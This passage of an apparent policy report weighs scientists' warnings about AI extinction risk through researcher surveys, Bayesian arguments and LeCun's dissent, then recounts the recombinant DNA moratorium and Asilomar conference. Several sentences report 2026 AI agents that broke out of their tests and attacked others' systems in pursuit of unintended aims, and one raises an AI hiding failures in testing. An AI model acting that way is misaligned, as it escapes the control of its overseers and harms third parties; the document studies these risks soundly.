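On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The title included the word "safety" again, but far fewer governments signed than at Bletchley.

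Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

It is unclear whether the Call or the appeal cites scientists' warnings, but Sunak and von der Leyen had quoted the extinction statement word for word. By November 2026 governments also had less need to quote scientists, because AI agents had attacked real targets that summer. Guterres does have a documented link to Bengio's work. When the UN panel published its preliminary report in July, he told reporters that the scientific data was now available and that leaders could no longer claim otherwise. The panel's next report is due in time for a UN conference in New York in May 2027, six months before Guterres's one-year deadline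 for governments to agree on a framework.

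## Whether the scientists who warned spoke for their field

When Sunak cited warnings from "the very pioneers of AI" in 2023, many listeners probably concluded that AI researchers in general were worried. If most weren't, a government that followed Hinton and Bengio was following a minority. The minority could still be right, but officials should know when they are siding with it. Researchers have surveyed the field several times since 2016, so we can test fairly directly whether most of it was worried.

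### Estimates of extinction in 2023

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues reached about 18,500 people who had published in 2022 at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 responses in October 2023, a 15 per cent response rate. Bengio was among the respondents who agreed to be named.

Each person answered one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The last column of the table gives the gap between the 25th and 75th percentile answers, so a larger number means wider disagreement.

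| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Spread of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the question, between 41 and 51 per cent put the probability at 10 per cent or more.

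The answers are rough impressions, and they also contradict each other. Respondents rated the event in the second row as more probable than the event in the first, but it can't be, because if people lose control of advanced AI and die out, then AI advances have caused extinction. Respondents probably rated it higher because a named mechanism is easier to imagine.

Grace and colleagues had asked the first two questions in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and got the same medians, with means of 15.7 and 20.5 per cent. But the forecast date changed. In 2022 researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060, and a year later they gave the same chance for 2047. Hinton's change of mind was also mainly about timing.

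The typical researcher already put the chance of extinction at about one in 20 before either man went public, and there is no sign that their warnings raised the figure. But only 149 people answered the first question in 2022, so a change of three or four points in the mean could have gone unnoticed.

Bengio differed from much of his field on the pace of AI development. The survey asked respondents what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose a slower pace, 27 per cent the current one and 38 per cent a faster one, which is weak support for the pause letter he had signed. But 70 per cent agreed with him that society should give AI safety research more priority.

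### What happens when the question changes

Some researchers thought the survey was loaded. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who had declined to take part, objected to questions that assume a machine able to do every task will eventually exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Dietterich's objection is easier to answer than van Erven's, because it applies to a separate question about the long-run effects of such machines, and the three questions in the table didn't depend on that assumption.

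In June and July 2024, a University College London team instead put an open question to researchers who had published AI papers: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3.4 per cent of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk, which ranked sixteenth. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, and hype, with 5.1 per cent, also ranked above existential risk. The team had invited 99,516 researchers and analysed 4,260 responses, fewer than one in twenty.

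Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, takes this as evidence that most AI researchers are not concerned, but the question can't show that. Only 4.5 per cent named bias and 4.0 per cent privacy, and nobody would conclude that AI researchers don't care about either. Someone who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance may still worry most about misinformation, because it is already here. The two surveys are compatible if few researchers think of extinction first but many give it a real probability when asked.

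A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that some people held both attitudes. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from one leading conference, and 111 replied. Of these, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

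Field also found that 63 per cent of respondents knew little or nothing of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to seek things like self-preservation and control. Hinton's argument depends on this idea. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas, and Field concludes that better explanation would help. That may be right, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about these ideas, and a single survey can't show whether the worry or the familiarity came first.

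### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer surveys mostly cover catastrophes smaller than extinction. Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Over three rounds, the experts saw each other's anonymous ratings and could revise their own. They gave 18 of 24 types of risk at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. They gave the highest chance to "dangerous capabilities", such as deception and self-copying.

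A standing panel of scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers gave forecasts in May and June 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). They considered one scenario in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another in which it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The table shows these results alongside individual estimates collected in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

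| Who | What counts as a catastrophe | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Within 100 years | Median 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | The same | 2100 | Median 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | The same | 2030 | Median 1% |
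| Saeri and colleagues, dangerous capabilities | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm | 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
| Hinton | Varies | Not fixed | 10–20% |
| Bengio | Varies | Not fixed | 20% |
| LeCun | Varies | Not fixed | Under 0.01% |

For 2030, one group of experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5 per cent and another put it at 1 per cent. They don't necessarily disagree, because the first figure covers events as limited as a single cyberattack that costs $100 billion, while the second covers only events that kill a tenth of humanity, or more than 800 million people. A politician who quotes the larger figure as the chance of "catastrophe" will mislead most listeners.

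Hinton's and Bengio's estimates are two to four times the 2023 survey median but close to the mean, and at least two fifths of respondents gave 10 per cent or more, so they spoke for a large, worried minority. LeCun's estimate is at most one five-hundredth of the median, so he represents the field less well than they do if the measure is distance from the typical researcher.

AI researchers who want slower development may have grown from a minority to a majority. In 2023, about a third preferred a slower pace. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. However, the questions differed, and that summer's runaway agents may have changed some minds.

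### How much a change of mind should count

Surveys count everyone equally, but a warning from a scientist who changed their mind might deserve extra weight. We can use Bayes' rule to estimate how much that warning should raise the probability that the danger is real. We used the same rule earlier to estimate the odds that a speaker was sincere. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose a listener starts with a 10 per cent probability that the danger is real. A known sceptic would start warning with probability 0.5 if it is real and 0.05 if it isn't. When the sceptic does warn, the listener's probability becomes

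$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.53$$

A warning conveys little when it comes from somebody who warns about most new technologies. If that person would warn with probability 0.95 when the danger is real and 0.80 when it isn't, their warning raises a listener's estimate of the probability that the danger is real only from 10 to about 12 per cent.

The best argument for listening to Hinton and Bengio rather than to people who had warned for years is that the two had been sceptics. That argument depends on the listener having picked a sceptic in advance and then waited to see what he would do, but the public heard about these two sceptics because they had changed their minds.

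Suppose the field has 100 eminent sceptics who decide independently. Even if there is no danger, each has a 5 per cent chance of switching, and the probability that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

If the danger is real, at least one famous sceptic is practically certain to change sides. A newspaper reader who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real, and learns only that some famous sceptic has changed sides, should therefore barely raise that estimate.

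The share of scientists who switch is the informative number. With these figures, about five of the 100 would switch if there were no danger and about 50 if there were. The evidence favours danger if at least 22 switch and safety if 21 or fewer do. The threshold is this high because each scientist who doesn't switch is evidence of safety.

Real scientists don't decide independently. Hinton and Bengio are old colleagues who reacted to the same chatbot within weeks of each other, so their reversals are weaker evidence than two independent ones would be. The same is true of sceptics who keep their view because everyone around them does. A count of scientists on either side is therefore weaker evidence than the formula implies.

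Nobody seems to have counted how many sceptics about existential risk changed sides in 2023. The nearest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In mid-2025, and again nine months later, the institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters (people with proven records of accurate prediction) how much AI would matter to society by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is a technology like electricity and level 9 is one like agriculture. Fifteen per cent raised their forecast by more than one level, 11 per cent lowered it by as much, and 74 per cent stayed within one level. These forecasts concern AI's importance rather than its danger, but they suggest that large changes of mind are fairly common and go both ways, while those reported on front pages are mostly alarming.

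### LeCun's technical disagreement

LeCun shared the Turing Award with the two men he disagrees with, and he has the same standing as they do. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) labels his position "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI". His position covers both how soon human-level AI will come and whether people will be able to control it.

On timing, he argues that systems which write one word after another will never reach human-level intelligence, however large they become. He supports this with a simple calculation, which assumes that each word has an independent probability $e$ of taking an answer off course and that the system can never recover. An answer of $n$ words then stays on course with probability $(1-e)^n$, which is less than 1 per cent when $e = 0.01$ and $n = 500$.

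LeCun's argument is weak where it assumes that the system can't recover from a mistake, since newer models often go back and correct their mistakes. In May 2026 the evaluation group METR tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the preview could complete software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, with 80 per cent reliability. If such a task takes 10,000 words of working, LeCun's formula implies that the model gets only about one word in 45,000 wrong. Errors could be that rare, but it is more plausible that the models correct them.

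Many of LeCun's colleagues shared his doubts, at least until recently. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Only 27 per cent of Field's respondents thought existing methods could produce it. Hinton and Bengio were in the minority on this point, although progress since then has fit their view better than LeCun's.

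On control, LeCun says that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. He argues that people have that desire because they evolved as social animals, and that engineers needn't build it into machines. He expects engineers to make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines. Hinton's argument from instrumental convergence doesn't require such a desire. The runaway agents of 2026 support Hinton on this point, because they attacked other people's systems while trying to do well on assigned tasks. But people discovered the attacks and responded, which is roughly how LeCun expects engineering to work.

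Scientists still disagree about whether people will always be able to recover from mistakes with AI, and no survey or incident so far can settle the question. A jet engine can't hide a failure in testing. If a future AI system could, people might be unable to correct the first serious mistake.

LeCun's employment doesn't settle the question either, though critics sometimes bring it up. He worked for Meta, which opposed regulation, and has since left to found a company based on a different approach to AI. The company gives him a commercial reason to say that chatbots are a dead end, but he made that claim long before he founded it.

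### Gebru and Whittaker on whose warnings are heard

Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Meredith Whittaker, now president of the messaging service Signal, had left the company in 2019 after helping to organise staff protests. In May 2023 Whittaker criticised Hinton for not supporting Gebru and others when they took risks to speak out. Hinton told CNN that their concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own.

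*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the grievances of both researchers who study discrimination and other present harms and people who worry about extinction. The researchers who study present harms say they struggled for years to get funding and attention. Some lost their jobs at companies that now spend money on distant dangers. They also see the people who worry about extinction as a narrow group, mostly well-educated white men, who are unlikely to be harmed by a biased algorithm themselves.

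There is good evidence for the part about attention, since journalists rely on a handful of AI experts. The comparison with Hinton also suggests that fame, timing and the subject of the warning probably mattered more than personal sacrifice. Gebru lost a job she wanted to keep, yet governments took more notice of Hinton, who left his partly because of his age.

None of this shows that Hinton is wrong about extinction, and believing one kind of warning doesn't require rejecting the other. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 86 per cent of researchers thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71 per cent thought the same of worsening inequality. Hoes and Gilardi found in experiments that reading about existential risk didn't make people less worried about present harms.

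People who worry about extinction also complain, according to Bristow and colleagues, that critics call them a cult or a marketing department instead of answering their arguments. The two camps nevertheless support many of the same policies, including accountability for developers. They differ mainly on how likely they think AI is to escape control. The time a senator spends on that risk will seem wasted to someone who thinks the chance is negligible, but not to someone who puts it at 20 per cent.

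### Whether the warnings serve the industry

Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates automated decision-making, called existential risk the AI industry's most successful strategy. Drawing on Whittaker's work, El Louadi (2025) similarly argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that talk of superintelligence distracts the public from a few companies' growing control of data and computing power. He also argues that it lets those companies present themselves as the only ones who can keep AI safe.

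Companies can gain from such talk because it makes their products sound powerful and can lead to expensive safety rules, which large companies can meet more easily than small ones. In a 2026 survey of 350 experts by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), regulatory capture by AI companies was one of the top concerns. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that the heads of several AI companies put the risk at around 10 to 25 per cent and continued to develop AI.

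But Hinton and Bengio had no such product to sell, and companies have mostly resisted what the two men asked for. Meta lobbied against SB 1047, and Altman turned against licences within two years of proposing them. This record fits a narrower version of the charge, that warnings suit the industry when they lead to summits and voluntary promises but not when they lead to bills with fines.

Motives are also a poor guide to whether a claim is true. Meta would have gained if everyone had believed LeCun, but that isn't an argument against him, just as Anthropic's interests aren't an argument against Bengio.

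### The charge of threat inflation

Political scientists use the term "threat inflation" for attempts by influential people to create more alarm than a disinterested analysis would justify. Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer developed the idea in a 2009 book on American foreign policy after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The threat from AI could be inflated without anyone lying, because scientists, campaigners and reporters might each exaggerate a little, and officials would hear the combined exaggeration.

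The signatories of the extinction statement ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which was not an exaggeration by the estimates of less prominent experts. In the June 2026 forecasts, the median expert attributed about two thirds of this century's risk of a global catastrophe to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30 per cent if it is slow. Some other warnings were exaggerated by the same standard. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the campaigner Eliezer Yudkowsky at over 95 per cent, which is far above almost any survey average.

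El Louadi mainly disputes claims of that kind. He argues that catastrophe would require AI to improve itself, become superintelligent and then turn out to have lethal goals, and that nobody had observed any of these steps by November 2025. He adds that progress was getting more expensive. Research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while the annual gain on a well-known test of general knowledge fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

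The test scores are weak evidence because gains have to shrink as models approach the maximum of 100 per cent. His point about the missing links has weakened since he made it. The agents that broke out of their tests in 2026 pursued aims that their developers had not intended, although they were not superintelligent and killed nobody. Their behaviour makes loss of control less speculative, but it does not make extinction probable.

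The charge is also that these scientists sounded too confident. An estimate of "10 to 20 per cent" sounds calculated. Grace and colleagues describe a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was put. Those who first saw the odds of other rare events gave far lower figures. AI researchers are probably less suggestible, but the difference between 10 and 20 per cent is too small to read much into.

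### Hinton on radiologists, and the limits of expertise

In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he said it might take ten. In 2025 The New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55 per cent more than in 2016. American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology that year. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

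His defence is partly fair, since software now helps radiologists measure organs and flag suspicious scans. But following his advice about training doctors would have worsened a shortage. Radiologists also advise surgeons, perform procedures and take legal responsibility for diagnoses. Hinton knew much less about what a hospital needs than about what neural networks could learn to recognise in images.

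He predicted change too early in one profession, but he later judged that he had underestimated how quickly AI as a whole would advance.

Other experts have also had to move their forecasts earlier. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues, the expected dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for the other 11. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast 33 per cent accuracy on a benchmark of hard programming tasks by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached that accuracy on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed.

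*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that nobody can have a track record of predicting general AI, so there is no way to check whose judgement to trust. Relying on good forecasters doesn't solve this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute ran an exercise with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all experts in their subjects, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Yet in an earlier tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on 38 shorter-term questions, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

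Scientists' expertise gives them even less authority on what governments should do. Someone can know how a network learns without knowing whether licences work better than liability, or how China would respond to a pause. In June 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count as restricting an initial release, because both models were already out.

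## The recombinant DNA moratorium and the Asilomar conference

In 1974 a group of American biologists warned about a technique that some of them had just invented, and laboratories around the world suspended its riskiest uses. Hinton and Bengio, by contrast, couldn't stop anyone from building AI by warning about it. Within three years of the 1974 warning, several of the biologists were fighting laws to regulate the technique. Their case is old enough to show how long such a warning can affect policy, and what happens when the danger turns out to be much smaller than the scientists feared.

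### What the biologists were afraid of

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They cut the pieces with enzymes that bacteria produce. In 1972 researchers found that one of these enzymes leaves "sticky" ends, which attach to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. A researcher can therefore open a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and copy), insert a gene from a frog or a virus, and put the ring back into a bacterium. Each time the bacterium divides, it copies the foreign gene along with its own.

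Most laboratories used *Escherichia coli*, a species with strains that live in the human gut. It can exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Biologists feared that an altered strain might infect a laboratory worker, spread to other people and pass on genes for a toxin, antibiotic resistance or cancer. Many of the researchers were biochemists with little training in handling germs. Some still sucked bacterial cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection.

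### From one postponed experiment to a moratorium

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In 1971 he and his colleagues planned to join its DNA to bacterial genes and put the result into *E. coli*. His student Janet Mertz described the plan that June at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. Fredrickson (1991) recounts the call in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. He directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, during the later controversy.

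Berg was indignant, according to *Distillations*' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history of the affair. But he consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment that autumn. He later told *Discover* that he couldn't know whether it was "100 percent safe".

Some reassuring evidence already existed. Manufacturers had grown the early polio vaccine in monkey cells, and some batches contained live SV40. In January 1973 Berg held a meeting on tumour viruses, where experts reviewed what they knew about the several million people who had received those batches and found no sign of extra cancers. This made the virus itself less frightening, but it was little help in judging the risk from gut bacteria that carried the virus's genes.

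Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California then made the technique so simple that almost any laboratory could use it. Boyer described their results at a conference in June 1973, and the participants voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. The conference's chairs, Singer and Söll (1973), wrote to the Academy's president to warn of new viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature". The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee. By then he was getting calls from scientists who wanted materials for what he called "some kind of horror experiment" and who had not thought about the risks.

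In July 1974 the committee published its answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). It asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily put off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The committee also asked researchers to think carefully before putting animal genes into bacteria, asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. It admitted that it was relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

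The 11 signatories of this "Berg letter" included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. Their request was more credible because they were asking for a halt to work they wanted to do themselves. David Baltimore, for example, set aside his own polio studies that used the technique.

By every account, scientists universally observed the moratorium. But nobody enforced it, so this means only that no breach came to light. Scientists in the field didn't always keep voluntary promises. Fredrickson reports that when Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, shared hybrid viruses on condition that recipients take precautions, several broke the agreement.

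Within seven months, the NIH had set up its advisory committee and the international meeting had taken place. Berg's influence is therefore much easier to trace than Bengio's influence on the US Senate.

### How the scientists matched precautions to risk

About 150 scientists met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Sixteen journalists attended and agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. Baltimore told the participants that if they couldn't agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

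The participants argued for three days. One working group proposed a long list of restrictions, and Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, asked which of its members had ever handled organisms that cause epidemics. The members admitted they had little experience. Watson called for ending the moratorium without adopting the restrictions. Maxine Singer asked him what had changed in the six months since he signed the letter.

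Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted what he called biological containment. Researchers would use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so an escape would do little harm. On the last evening, lawyers frightened the audience by explaining what scientists might owe if somebody got hurt. The organisers worked through the night on a statement, and the participants approved it the next day with four or five votes against. Watson and Cohen, who had signed the Berg letter, voted no. Cohen objected that he couldn't support a text without seeing the final wording.

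Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out the rules in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Their principle was that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

| Risk | Main precautions | Bacteria and gene carriers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking | Ordinary | Joining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes in nature |
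| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates fine droplets | Ordinary, until safer ones exist | Joining DNA from bacteria that don't normally exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, filters, lower air pressure inside the laboratory | Weakened | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria |
| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of all waste | Weakened and rigorously tested | Making a virulent germ resistant to more antibiotics |

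Scientists were still barred from copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying genes for toxins, or growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

The rankings were educated guesses. For instance, the organisers ranked mammalian DNA as riskier than frog DNA because it seemed more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. They called their estimates "difficult and intuitive at first" and expected to revise them. In the meantime, researchers could begin the less dangerous experiments.

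The day after the conference, the new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the guidelines' four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. At EK2, researchers had to use bacteria of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, they also had to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

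The expected number of bacteria that survive an accident is $N \times s$, where $N is the number that escape and $s$ is the fraction of those that survive. A millilitre of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria, so spilling that much at EK2, where $s$ is $10^{-8}$, would leave about $10^9 \times 10^{-8} = 10$ alive. Spilling 10 litres would leave about 100,000, which helps explain why the scientists at Asilomar wanted to limit volume. The weakened strains later proved hardier than their designers had believed, so the true numbers would have been higher.

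### The Cambridge hearings

The scientists left Asilomar thinking they had calmed the public. Newspapers responded with frightening headlines, and Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearings two months later, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy" and "making it in private" (quoted in *Germ Line Gene Editing*).

In 1976 Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for the riskier experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting with Harvard, warned that something like Frankenstein's monster might crawl out of the building. The city council held a televised hearing on 23 June, the day the NIH issued its guidelines. Two weeks later the council voted for a three-month halt and a review by local residents.

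The residents on the review board included a nun, an engineer and a community activist. They visited laboratories, watched a debate between Nobel laureates and heard more than 100 hours of testimony. They then recommended that the work continue under rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's, and the council made these rules law in February 1977. Once they had time to study the question, the laypeople reached almost the same conclusion as the experts, although many scientists had dreaded public involvement. The process delayed the research by some months.

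### How the scientists turned against regulation

Other towns considered their own restrictions, and by 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills. Representative Richard Ottinger of New York proposed fines of up to $50,000 and prison sentences for breaking the NIH rules. Kennedy wanted a national commission to license laboratories. Under his bill, scientists who broke the rules could have faced fines of $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*.

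Distillations says that most of Kennedy's 11 commissioners would have been non-scientists. But Fields reported at the time, in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, that six members had to be non-biologists, who could still be doctors or physicists.

Several of the scientists who had raised the alarm now opposed these proposals. Berg told Congress that attempts to control the content and methods of research would stifle creativity and discourage young scientists. Norton Zinder had told the committee planning the Berg letter that if its members had "any guts at all" they would tell people not to do the experiments. But in 1977 he lobbied furiously against a restrictive bill passed by New York's legislature, which Governor Hugh Carey vetoed, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015).

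Many researchers had asked Congress that spring for uniform national rules because they feared a patchwork of local bans. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* describes how Harvard lobbied for a federal law that would override local ones, then withdrew its support from a House bill when an amendment weakened the override. AI companies and their allies in Congress made a similar argument against state laws in 2025.

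Watson rejected the moratorium most strongly. He said he had been a "jackass" to sign the Berg letter, and called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" that scientists should be ashamed of. He titled a 1978 paper *Democratization of the Asilomar Folly*. But he had turned against the moratorium by February 1975, before there was much new evidence about the hazard. He objected mainly to the delay and the prospect of regulation.

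Berg waited longer and had better reasons. In February 1978 he wrote in a draft revision of his letter that more than 250 studies had produced no indication of harm. Sullivan reported in *Legislative the Laboratories* that some of the first scientists to raise the alarm had become convinced that the work could be done in "absolute safety".

The 250 studies could not have justified that much confidence. Suppose each study had the same independent probability, $p$, of causing visible harm. The chance of seeing no harm in 250 studies would be

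$$(1-p)^{250}$$

The chance of a clean record stays above 5 per cent unless the risk per study, $p$, is greater than about 1.2 per cent. A clean record therefore couldn't rule out a risk of one in 100 per study, and by 1980 the NIH was funding more than 1,000 projects. Any cancers would also have taken years to appear.

Research on the bacterium was more reassuring. At a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, scientists concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut pathogen. Anderson and a colleague had already presented evidence at Asilomar that the strain rarely passed its plasmids to other gut bacteria, but that meeting moved too fast for most participants to absorb it.

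The bills were already failing, so Berg never published his revised letter. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill, and Congress passed none of them. Scientists' opposition clearly influenced Kennedy's decision and Carey's veto. Berg also credited the prospect of commercial products, which he believed made people lose interest in a ban. It also helped that no accident had occurred.

### What lasted

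The NIH substantially relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978 and published the new version in January 1979. Singer said in *Interview with Dr. Maxine F. Singer* (Yanow, 1979) that the new version contained a procedure for continual revision. A year later the NIH moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. By 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on the research.

The institutions lasted much longer than the strict rules. The advisory committee held its forty-second meeting in 1990, and the NIH kept it until 2019, when the agency set up a panel on new biotechnology in general. Laboratories also became safer. Berg and the Harvard geneticist George Church regard better physical precautions as one of Asilomar's most important results.

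By this report's measure of durability, the biologists were very successful, although the danger they warned about hardly existed. An institution's long life therefore doesn't prove that the warning behind it was right. Hinton and Bengio's supporters can point to testing institutes and a UN panel, but these could also outlast the reasons for creating them.

### Whether Asilomar was a success

In a television interview in 1977, Berg would not say whether he would do it again, and he told a senator that the experience had become "nightmarish and disastrous". As he got older, he became proud of it. He thought that scientists who drew attention to the dangers of their own work earned trust they would have lost if somebody else had exposed those dangers. Singer was satisfied that they had got "reasonable regulations but not legislation", according to the National Science and Technology Medals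 Foundation's *Maxine F. Singer*.

*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) is the most detailed assessment written with AI in mind. Katja Grace, who later led the surveys of AI researchers, wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. The institute had an interest in finding that early warnings work, but her verdict is mixed. She concludes that the scientists achieved nearly all their immediate aims, including the moratorium and the guidelines, but prevented little harm because recombinant DNA posed little danger. She adds that precautions against an unlikely catastrophe can be reasonable, and that experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known the danger was small.

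Her account also includes evidence of self-interest. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were dangerous. Pollack, whose phone call began the affair, said he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake.

Critics object most to what the conference left out. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda, although one working group recommended a treaty against military uses. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, complained that the participants considered only the experiments they wanted to do and ignored commercial uses. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argued that by defining the problem as laboratory safety, scientists turned a political question into a technical one that they could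 answer themselves. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian at Arizona State University, has criticised Asilomar's legacy for letting scientists decide which risks deserve public debate and leaving everyone else to react.

Some people made these objections at the time. Members of Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent the conference an open letter calling for public participation before research resumed. The participants did not formally discuss the letter. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who spoke, told them that weighing risks against benefits was "a social decision" and that they were not competent to make it.

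Berg and Baltimore replied that the conference worked because it kept to scientific questions. They were probably right, since 150 people were unlikely to settle the ethics of human genetic engineering in three and a half days. But the conference's narrow agenda doesn't explain why nobody organised a comparable meeting on the questions it left out.

The omission of weapons looks worse in hindsight. The Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme in the 1970s, and its scientists later used genetic engineering to make germs resistant to antibiotics. The Berg letter's signatories had worried about creating such germs by accident. Baltimore has played down the danger of engineered weapons, saying that natural organisms still make more promising ones. He also thinks that worry about recombinant weapons drew attention away from natural ones, which would mean that the debate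 distorted policy even in an area the organisers had tried to avoid.

### The 2025 anniversary and the warning about mirror bacteria

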